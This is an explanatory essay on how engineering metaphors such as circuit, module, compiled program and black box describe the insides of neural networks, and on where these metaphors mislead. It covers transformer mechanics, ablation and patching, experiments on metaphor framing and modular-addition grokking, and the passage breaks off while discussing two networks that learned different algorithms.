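# Engineering metaphors for the inside of neural networks, and where they mislead

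## Which engineering words describe the inside of a neural network, and what do they mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function and the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but not the weights' final values. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that take a stretch of text and return a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, which they describe largely in engineering words such as circuit, component, module, compiled program, pipeline and communication channel. People also speak more loosely of a dial, which turns some trait of a model up or down, and of a black box.

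Most of these words have a technical meaning in neural network research, but all of them mean more in the trades they come from. For example, an electronics engineer can assume several things about a circuit on a board that the mathematical definition of a circuit in a neural network does not include.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A learned table gives each token a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96). After the final layer, a matrix converts the last token's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

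Each layer holds two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector that comes in. Each adds something to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out in two lines. With *h* for the incoming vectors, and leaving aside a rescaling step, a layer computes:

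*h′* = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

After any layer, the vector equals the original token vector plus the output of every block so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues preferred that name to the older "embedding" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) because it emphasizes the addition.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, after scaling and a softmax, fixes how heavily the first position draws on the second. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the residual stream. Textbooks usually stack the results *r*₁, *r*₂, … of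 all the heads and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and obtain

*W*[*r*₁; *r*₂; …] = *W*₁*r*₁ + *W*₂*r*₂ + …

so that every head contributes a term of its own to a sum. This is plain algebra and holds for any transformer of the standard design. It makes the heads of a layer separable as terms. Whether they also do separate jobs is a different matter, on which the algebra has no bearing.

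The MLP computes *W*₂σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂. The first matrix produces a set of hidden units, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The function σ acts on each unit separately (in the original transformer, it replaced negative values with zero), and the second matrix maps the results back to the size of the stream. Each hidden unit is called a neuron, and its output is its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for any other intermediate value the network computes. Activations depend on the input text, while the weights are fixed after training.

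Gradient descent sets the weights. It runs the network on some text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes those changes and repeats the process over a very large amount of text. No step assigns a task to a particular head or neuron. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work in this field at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, contrasted this with ordinary software in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Programmers write a design document, then write source code, and then compile it. Training a network goes straight from the objective to the finished parameters, with nothing like source code in between.

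Heads, neurons and layers are specified in a network's architecture, but features are not. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually taken to be a direction in the space of activations. For a direction φ, the dot product of φ with the activation vector *h* measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant as well as correlated with a concept, so raising or suppressing it must shift the behaviour that goes with that concept. Some features line up with a single neuron, but many do not, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that networks store more features than they have neurons, in overlapping directions.

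### Ablation and activation patching

Watching activations shows which ones correlate with which inputs. To learn whether the network uses a part, researchers change that part and look at the output. They mostly use two methods to do this, and one example (with made-up numbers) illustrates both.

Ablation removes the contribution of one part of a network, such as a single attention head. For example, given the text "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to", a competent model predicts "Anna". The logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom" is a measure *M* of that preference. To ablate a head, the researcher runs the text again, replaces the head's output with zero or its average output, and lets everything after it run as usual. If *M* drops from 3 to 1, the head was contributing to the choice of "Anna".

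Activation patching needs a second text that differs from the first in one respect, here the giver's name: "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave a coin to". For this text the model predicts "Tom", and *M* is −3. The researcher records the head's output at the last position, then reruns the first text with the recorded value in place of the head's own output at that position, changing nothing else. If *M* falls from 3 to −1, replacing that one activation has made the model predict "Tom" for a sentence in which Tom is the giver.

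Barez and colleagues define the effect of a patch as *M* before minus *M* after, here 3 − (−1) = 4. The two runs differ by 6 in *M*, so patching this head moves the prediction two thirds of the way from one run to the other. This fraction can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes erratic when the two runs have nearly the same score.

Patching and ablation answer slightly different questions. If a head only signals that some name must come next, its output is much the same for both texts, so patching it shows almost no effect, but ablating it may ruin the prediction. Patching isolates whatever differs between the two runs, which the researcher controls by choosing the second text. A finer variant, path patching, replaces the activation that one chosen part receives from another and leaves it unchanged for all other parts.

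Researchers can use the same operations to test whether a group of parts is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The group is necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher keeps the group and overwrites everything outside it with activations from the second text. Faithfulness is the general term for how closely a proposed explanation reproduces what the full network does. Researchers can measure whether a head matters for "Anna" with these tests, but calling it a "name-copying head" is an interpretation that needs evidence from many other texts.

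### The vocabulary, word by word

*Circuit* has the most exact definition. The operations a network performs on an input form a graph *G*, with the operations as nodes and an arrow from each one to any that uses its result. The arrows never form a loop, so *G* is directed and acyclic. A circuit is a subgraph *C* ⊆ *G* that contributes to a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues allow attention blocks, MLPs or features as nodes and treat the edges as flow of information. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and require the subgraph to be the minimal one responsible for the task.

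Any selection of nodes and arrows satisfies *C* ⊆ *G*, so the relation alone excludes very little. The empirical claims are that the circuit is "responsible" and "minimal", and researchers have to establish both through ablation and patching. The definition also lets researchers choose the graph's level of detail. They can represent the same network as a graph of a few hundred blocks, of neurons, or of learned features, and a circuit in one graph need not match a circuit in another. The analogy with electronics is imperfect because current needs a closed loop, while a circuit in a network has no loops by definition.

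Elhage and colleagues use "circuit" in a second sense, for products of matrices within one attention head. The "QK circuit" combines the query and key matrices and determines where the head attends. The "OV circuit" combines the value and output matrices and determines how an attended token affects the logits. In a one-layer model, each amounts to a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

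*Component* here means a part fixed by the architecture, such as an attention head, a neuron or a layer. But in their chapter on evaluation, Barez and colleagues use "model components" for any unit of analysis, including features, connections and entire circuits. The difference matters because the code defines the exact boundaries of an architectural part, while a learned feature has no exact boundaries until a method identifies it.

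*Module* has two uses. Programmers use it for a block of the architecture, as in "the attention module." In research on what networks learn, it means a group of parts that interact strongly with each other but weakly with the rest of the network, and that together perform a distinct function. A network built from architectural blocks may have no modules in this second sense.

The *compiled program* metaphor comes from Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), which likens the weights to a program's binary and the architecture to the processor that runs it. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses the same comparison to define mechanistic interpretability.

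A *pipeline* is a series of stages, each working on the output of the one before. Before neural networks became standard, language software was often built this way, with one program to label parts of speech, another to parse the sentence, and so on. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall early studies in which the lower layers of language models encoded local properties of the text, an order that resembles those older systems.

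*Communication channel* describes the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues chose the term because the stream does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. They also give "read" and "write" precise meanings. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector.

Steering means adding a chosen direction φ to a network's activations *h* to push its behaviour one way, so that *h* becomes *h* + αφ. The *dial* corresponds to α, the number that one turns up or down.

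Finally, a *black box* is something people study from outside. Barez and colleagues apply the term to methods that examine only pairs of inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) compares such methods to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour. Others use the term for the network itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that models were inscrutable black boxes. One sense can easily apply without the other. Anyone who has a model's weights can look up every number in it and change any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

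| Word | Technical definition | What the engineering source adds |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | A subgraph *C* of the computational graph *G*, said to carry out one behaviour | Definite boundaries; wires that carry all of the current; a diagram older than the device |
| Component | A part fixed by the architecture, such as a head, a neuron or a layer | A separable part with one specified function, the same in every device that contains it |
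| Module | A group of parts that interact strongly with each other, weakly with the rest, and do a job of their own | A designed interface; replacement without disturbance elsewhere |
| Compiled program | The trained weights, with the architecture as the machine that runs them | Source code that once existed; discrete instructions; a programmer's intentions |
| Pipeline | Layers that run in a fixed order | One task per stage; no access to anything but the previous stage's output |
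| Communication channel | The residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to | A sender, an intended receiver and a code that both share |
| Dial | A coefficient α on a direction φ that a researcher adds to the activations | A smooth and calibrated response in one quantity, with no side effects |
| Black box | A model known only by its inputs and outputs, or one that nobody understands | A sealed case with an orderly mechanism inside |

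### Where the words came from

Researchers described trained networks in engineering terms well before the present field had a name. Barez and colleagues recount that in the 1990s Giles, Omlin and others modelled recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, as finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Language researchers also occasionally wrote of "mechanisms" when they meant the algorithm a network implements.

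"Circuit" came to neural network research through biology. Neuroscientists use the word for groups of interconnected nerve cells, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew on both neuroscience and cell biology. It described its programme as a kind of "cellular biology of deep learning" and borrowed the term "circuit motif" from systems biology, where it means a pattern that recurs in networks of genes or nerve cells. The essay also has some connection to electronics, since it reports circuits that compute AND, OR and XOR over visual features, but its main argument is by analogy with the microscope.

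The essay made three claims about neural networks, modeled on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839. Schwann's third claim was badly wrong, which the essay notes as a reminder that its own claims are also speculative.

1. *Features* are the fundamental unit of neural networks, correspond to directions, and are open to rigorous study. The leading example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a family of neurons responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to its own orientation. Seven lines of evidence support this reading. In one of them the researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, from their understanding alone, and largely reproduced the original's responses.
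2. *Circuits* are features connected by weights, and they are open to study in the same way. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. Detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit. A larger circuit, across four layers, handles dog heads in two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, and then unites them.
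3. *Universality* holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The essay shows curve detectors in four different vision networks and calls this evidence anecdotal.

The second claim can be tested directly, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. The evidence for the first two claims is detailed, but it covers a small number of neurons, mostly in one vision model. The essay also reports many smaller connections outside its main account of the curve detectors. The researchers did not understand what many of these did, so even in this founding example, the edge of the circuit was where they had stopped following connections.

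In the glossary of *Zoom In*, an edge joins two nodes only if they are in adjacent layers. That definition suits an image classifier like InceptionV1 but not a transformer, where the fortieth layer can still read what the second added to the residual stream. When Elhage and colleagues extended the research to language models, they therefore needed a different picture, and they took its terms from telecommunications and computing: channel, reading and writing, bandwidth, and reverse engineering. They studied very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and named the missing MLPs as a major weakness of the work. In the two-layer models they found a circuit of two attention heads. One head copies information about each token to the position after it. A head in the next layer, called the induction head, uses that information to find what followed the current token the last time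 it appeared and raises the probability of the same continuation, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts "B". Barez and colleagues consider these two heads sufficient for the behaviour in the small model, but they consider the corresponding mechanism in larger models more complex.

The adjective "mechanistic" came into use in the same years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. By 2024 they could distinguish four meanings, ranging from a strict one (an account of the causal steps between input and output) to a purely social one (whatever members of a certain community publish). Kowalska and Kwaśnicka quote a definition from the philosophers of science Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who define a mechanism as a structure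 that performs a function in virtue of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. This definition assumes that the structure has parts with their own operations.

Recent definitions of "feature" and "circuit" make weaker claims than the founding ones did. In 2020, the claim was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that their connections form circuits. Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as a common way to represent and describe a mechanism, and they name the automata of the 1990s as another. They are also cautious about features, noting that finding a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests does not show that this direction is the only or complete form in which the model represents refusal. Because the words have stayed the same, a reader who meets "circuit" without its definition will still think of a device with wires.

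A few of the implications that these words add to their definitions are true by construction. For example, attention heads do contribute separate terms to a layer's output. The other implications don't follow from the definitions, so we need experiments to find out which are true of trained networks, and of which networks.

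## How can a metaphor mislead, and do metaphors change how people reason?

Every metaphor fits its subject in some ways and not in others, so a mismatch alone does not make it misleading. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse used the comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls to distinguish three parts of an analogy. The positive analogy contains the properties that molecules and billiard balls share, such as motion and collision. The negative analogy contains the properties of billiard balls that molecules lack, such as colour. The neutral analogy contains the properties of billiard balls that physicists have not yet confirmed or ruled out for molecules. Hesse considered the neutral analogy the most useful of the three because it gives physicists predictions to test.

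The properties of a circuit can be sorted in the same way. Electronic circuits and neural networks both pass intermediate results from one part to the next along connections, so this property belongs to the positive analogy. The closed loop that current needs belongs to the negative analogy. Definite boundaries start in the neutral analogy, and experiments may move them to the positive analogy for one network and the negative analogy for another.

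A metaphor misleads when people assume that the two things it compares share a property, when in fact they don't (the property is part of the "negative analogy") or nobody has tested whether they do. By this definition, the same word can mislead one reader but not another, and it can be accurate for a small network but misleading for a large one.

Richard Boyd argued in "Metaphor and Theory Change" (1979) that scientists cannot always avoid this problem by using only literal terms. Some metaphors only help with teaching, such as the comparison of the atom to a small solar system, which a physicist can replace with a full literal description. Others, which Boyd called theory-constitutive, are part of the theory itself. His main example was cognitive psychology, where researchers described thought as information processing before they had any literal terms for the same claims. Such a metaphor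 lets scientists refer to something they do not yet fully understand, and they make the term more exact as they learn more.

Researchers can replace "circuit" with "subgraph" without losing any meaning when they mean only the structure. They have no equally exact substitute for the claim that the subgraph *carries out* a behaviour, because they still disagree about which tests would establish it. Boyd's argument is a reason to keep the word for now, but it doesn't help determine which of the word's implications are true.

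### Three harms

The simplest way a metaphor can mislead is by leading someone to a false inference. For example, someone who knows that a technician can swap a component on a circuit board without disturbing the rest might conclude that a researcher can do the same with an attention head. Experiments can correct this kind of error quickly because the inference can be tested.

A metaphor can also lead researchers to make a poor choice of what to study, which is harder to notice than a false belief. A researcher may believe nothing false about a network and still spend years looking for small subgraphs because the word "circuit" made them seem the obvious target. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers typically choose their level of description arbitrarily, for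 example because earlier studies used it. Some assumed that neurons were the right level, and later work on superposition suggested that directions in activation space were. Vilas and colleagues do not blame metaphors for this, but a word that already names the parts makes it easier to adopt a level without considering others.

The third harm is that a metaphor can make an audience overconfident. A paper may define "circuit" carefully and report that its circuit reproduces only part of a behaviour. But a reader who remembers only that researchers found the circuit for that behaviour will think the researchers understand it about as well as an engineer understands an amplifier.

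The AI researcher Drew McDermott described a version of this problem in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976). He complained about "wishful mnemonics", the names that programmers give to parts of a program after the abilities they hope the parts will have. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and may fool himself as well as his readers. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, should have been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

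McDermott mainly criticised words for mental abilities, but his test also works for engineering words. If a sceptic renames a "name-copying head" as "head 6 in layer 9", the result of an ablation still holds, but the claim that the head copies names needs separate evidence, for example from texts where copying a name would be a mistake. Interpretability researchers are in a better position than McDermott's programmers because they usually have some evidence about a part before they name it, but the name often covers more cases than the evidence does.

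### Experiments on readers

All three harms assume that words influence what people conclude or investigate. The best-known experiments on this are in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Students read a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures. The students then wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders, working blind, sorted the answers into enforcement (such as more police and harsher sentences) and social reform (such as better education and a stronger economy). Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who had read about a beast and 56% from those who had read about a virus. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% of students pointed to the metaphor, while most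 pointed to the statistics.

In a second experiment, the versions differed by only one word, and the result was similar. In the third, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either metaphor. The effect disappeared, so the word influenced people only when it described the crime.

The task in the last two experiments was closer to choosing what to study. People picked one of four topics to investigate before advising the city: education, the economy, the police or the prisons. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group picked the police or the prisons. When it was in the last sentence, just before the question, it had no detectable effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If this applies to technical writing, a metaphor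 in a title or a definition would matter more than one in a closing remark.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced people. They also noticed that the rest of the paragraph contained other metaphors, such as weakened "defense systems", which could support either metaphor. They therefore added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and wrote a second set of texts without the supporting metaphors. In the first two of their four experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before they read the text.

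Participants ranked five policies, and Steen and colleagues scored each person's top two from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). Reading about crime moved people towards enforcement, from 1.16 to 1.44 in a Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in an American one, whether the text called crime a beast, a virus or a problem. The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The fourth had 1,026, which the researchers calculated was enough, and the average scores were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

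Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), focusing on one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Both teams had counted this as enforcement. People in the earlier research had rated it 59 on average, on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but a new sample in 2014 rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and reanalysed the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment together with a new experiment of their own. With the policy reclassified, 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of the virus group.

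The same 876 answers give the opposite result under the old classification, with enforcement at about 54% for the beast and 61% for the virus. Because the result reverses when one answer option is reclassified, it is weak evidence for either side. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's other new experiment avoids this problem because it offered only two policies, street patrols and education reform. The beast group chose patrols more often than the virus group, by 61.0% to 53.4% (*p* = .039). The effect size was *w* = .09, just below the .1 that statisticians conventionally call small.

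| Experiment | What people did | Answers | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, no. 1 | Proposed a solution; several metaphorical phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| The same, no. 2 | Proposed a solution; one metaphorical word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| The same, no. 3 | Gave a synonym for the word, then read a report without it | 220 | 64% | 65% |
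| The same, no. 4 | Chose a topic to investigate; metaphor first | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| The same, no. 5 | Chose a topic to investigate; metaphor last | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues, no. 4 | Ranked five policies (first choice counted) | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, no. 2 | Chose between two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while supporters of different political parties differed by only 8 or 9. In the two-policy experiment of 2015, the metaphor shifted answers by about 8 points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22. The effect may be real, but the later result does not support the claim that one word matters more than party loyalty.

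Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also find a small average effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) compared metaphorical messages with literal ones and found an average correlation with attitude change of *r* = .07, or about half of one per cent of the variation in attitudes. The correlation rose to .42 when a message used a single new metaphor, early on, for a familiar subject. Engineering words for neural networks rarely meet these conditions, because researchers have used most of them for years and the general public does not know the subject well.

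Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled 91 studies of political messages with 34,783 participants. They separated metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. For example, a news report that dwells on who is ahead in the polls treats an election as a race, even if it uses no racing terms. Both kinds of metaphor shifted beliefs and attitudes compared with non-metaphorical messages, and the concepts had the larger effect. If the same is true outside politics, replacing "circuit" with "subgraph" will do little to change how someone reasons if they still imagine separate parts joined by wires. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), including Thibodeau, describe framing as powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

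Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite an older study that is closer to engineering. In 1983, Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner found that people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether they thought of it as flowing water or a moving crowd. The water picture helped with combinations of batteries, which resemble pumps or reservoirs. The crowd picture helped with resistors, which resemble gates, since it is easy to see that two gates side by side let more people through than one. Each picture helped with some problems and caused mistakes in others, much as Hesse's account would predict.

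No published study appears to have measured whether engineering metaphors change how interpretability researchers choose experiments or read their results. The experiments above tested students and online volunteers, mostly on political questions, and experts who know the mathematical definition of a circuit may be harder to influence. A study could adapt the task of choosing what to investigate by giving researchers identical ablation results, described to half of them in terms of circuits and to the other half in neutral terms, and asking which experiment they would run next. Until someone runs such a study, any evidence that "circuit" has misdirected researchers has to come from the field's own papers.

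### The radio and the microprocessor

Biologists argued about parts and functions well before interpretability researchers did. In "Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?" (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined his colleagues trying to repair a broken radio by their usual methods. They would obtain many identical working radios, remove parts or shoot the radios with metal particles, and record which damage caused which fault. They would end up with a long catalogue of parts whose loss silences the radio. Lazebnik doubted that the catalogue would help them repair a radio whose parts were all intact but badly tuned. An engineer could repair it with a diagram and a quantitative description of each part.

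Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt more of the engineers' formal language. Some critics of interpretability now want researchers to move the other way, towards the language of biology. Lazebnik also proposed that people understand a system when they can fix it. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, made this test precise. Someone who claims to have reverse-engineered a system must supply a short program that takes a desired behaviour and returns a minimal set of changes that would produce it. The program has to be short so that it cannot store a simulation of the whole system and try every possible change. Under certain assumptions, they proved that no procedure can reverse-engineer every system in this sense, although they worked out solutions for several simple ones. Under this definition, saying that a system has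 been reverse-engineered is a much stronger claim than listing its important parts.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real version of Lazebnik's thought experiment. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. Hobbyists had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 of its transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could use an exact simulation. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

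They chose a chip because engineers already know what a correct explanation of it looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit consists of adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. The neuroscience methods found patterns, but nothing like this description. For example, an analysis of the wiring diagram sorted the transistors into several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. Some of the groups did correspond to real differences in use, such as transistors that hold a stored value, but together they did not explain how the processor works.

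In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from the simulation and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. If removing a brain region stopped only one behaviour, a neuroscientist might say that the region was responsible for that behaviour. By the same reasoning, the transistors needed for only one game would be Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and are not specific to any game.

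A made-up example shows how a general-purpose part can look specific. Suppose a transistor in an adder passes the carry from the third binary digit to the fourth. Game A adds 5 and 2 when it starts, which in binary is 0101 + 0010 = 0111, or 7. This sum needs no carries, so the adder gets it right without the transistor. Game B adds 5 and 3, or 0101 + 0011. The correct answer is 1000, or 8, but without the carry the adder returns 0000, and the game crashes.

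The transistor does the same job in both games, but an experimenter who tested only these two would find it necessary for B and unnecessary for A. If a programmer changed game A so that it also added 5 and 3, the transistor would become necessary for A too, without any change to the chip. It looks specialised because the two games use different sums. The 1,565 transistors with no effect are not necessarily spare parts either, since other programs might depend on them.

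The MOS 6502 is literally a circuit. Engineers designed it, its boundaries are exact, and a complete diagram exists. The Donkey Kong mistake is to assume that each part of a machine serves one of the machine's visible behaviours, which is not generally true even of machines. In Hesse's terms, the property is missing from the source of the metaphor as well as from its target. The mistake therefore doesn't come from a poor fit between an engineering word and a biological or learned system. Even if researchers showed that a neural network had parts as distinct as transistors, they could not infer a part's function from the behaviour that its removal destroys.

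The chip experiment is a limited guide to neural networks. Jonas and Kording used a crude measure, whether a game started, and each game uses the processor in many ways at once. They suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Activation patching comes closer to this because it isolates a single difference between two texts. The experiment is strongest as evidence against simply ablating a component during an ordinary task and then labeling it.

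Interpretability researchers often stop at about that point. Vilas and colleagues write that many studies equate a mechanistic explanation with finding the components that have a causal effect, and don't specify what those components do. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, warns that experiments on language models have already produced "localization illusions", in which an intervention ties a function to the wrong part of the network.

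## Can a trained network be read back like a compiled program?

A compiler translates source code that people can read into a binary, which is a string of numbers that a processor can run. The translation usually discards comments and variable names. A reverse engineer who has only the binary, such as an analyst studying a computer virus, works out what each stretch of memory holds and what the instructions do with it, then writes an equivalent program that people can read.

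A trained network never had source code, so reading it back means finding a readable program that does what the network does, by the same steps. Researchers have come close to this for some very small networks, but for large language models they have found only fragments of one. A network may also have more than one such program.

### The comparison, row by row

Olah calls this "quite a deep analogy" and sets it out in pairs. The third column below adds what each pair implies.

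| Ordinary program | Neural network | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Slow work with no standard recipe |
| Program binary | Parameters | A complete description of the behaviour, of finite length |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Architecture | One machine can run many different programs |
| Program state or memory | Activations of a layer | Contents that change with every input |
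| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | Pieces with a meaning of their own, which people can name |

The row on parameters addresses the objection that a language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens, so nobody can check them one by one. A reverse engineer studying an operating system has the same problem and avoids it by reading the code, which is long but does not grow with the number of inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, so they could serve the same purpose if people can learn to read them.

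Most of the difficulty is in working out what a network's variables are. The instruction *y* = *x* + 5 means little until someone knows what *x* and *y* stand for. Processors work on bytes, which encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte and makes programs easier to read. Olah suggests that activation functions similarly encourage networks to keep one feature in each neuron, though he concedes that polysemantic neurons do not fit this pattern. He says finding variables people can interpret is arguably "the central task" and matters more than finding modules. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but it would be much harder to follow if its memory did not divide into variables.

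Someone who accepts the comparison will also expect a network to run one underlying algorithm, although the table doesn't include this property. Ordinary programs usually have it because somebody designed them to carry out a particular method.

### Addition on a clock face

The best evidence for the comparison comes from networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly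 all the others right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

The algorithm the researchers found in the weights works like a clock face. For addition modulo 12, each number gets an angle of 30° times its value, so 5 becomes 150° and 9 becomes 270°. These add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the angle for 2.

The network does not hold an angle as a single number. It holds the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle: (−0.87, 0.5) for 5 and (0, −1) for 9. Two identities from trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum:

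cos(150° + 270°) = cos 150° cos 270° − sin 150° sin 270° = (−0.87)(0) − (0.5)(−1) = 0.5

sin(150° + 270°) = sin 150° cos 270° + cos 150° sin 270° = (0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°. The final step scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between this point and the point for *c*. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

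The right answer scores only 0.13 more than the next-best answers, and with 113 numbers on the circle the gap would be less than 0.002. The network widens the gap by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Suppose a second circle for modulo 12 places each number at 150° times its value. On that circle, 1 and 3 are 150° away from the right answer, 2, so they score −0.87. With the scores from both circles added together, the right answer gets a total of 2, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0, and no other answer gets more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles.

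The researchers checked this reading in several ways. A formula with one cosine term for each of the five circles accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula for a single circle. When the researchers replaced those neurons' outputs with the formula, the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%.

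For this network, the comparison with a compiled program holds well. A person can write the algorithm in a few lines, and its variables have names, such as the angle of the first number and the angle of the sum. A programmer would have written a different algorithm, one that adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is too large. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, even though the network is small and solves one simple task with a single circuit.

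### The clock and the pizza

Similar networks can learn different programs for the same task, so a program read out of one may not describe another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had its attention fixed so that it always weighted the two numbers equally. Both learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but their logits followed different formulas.

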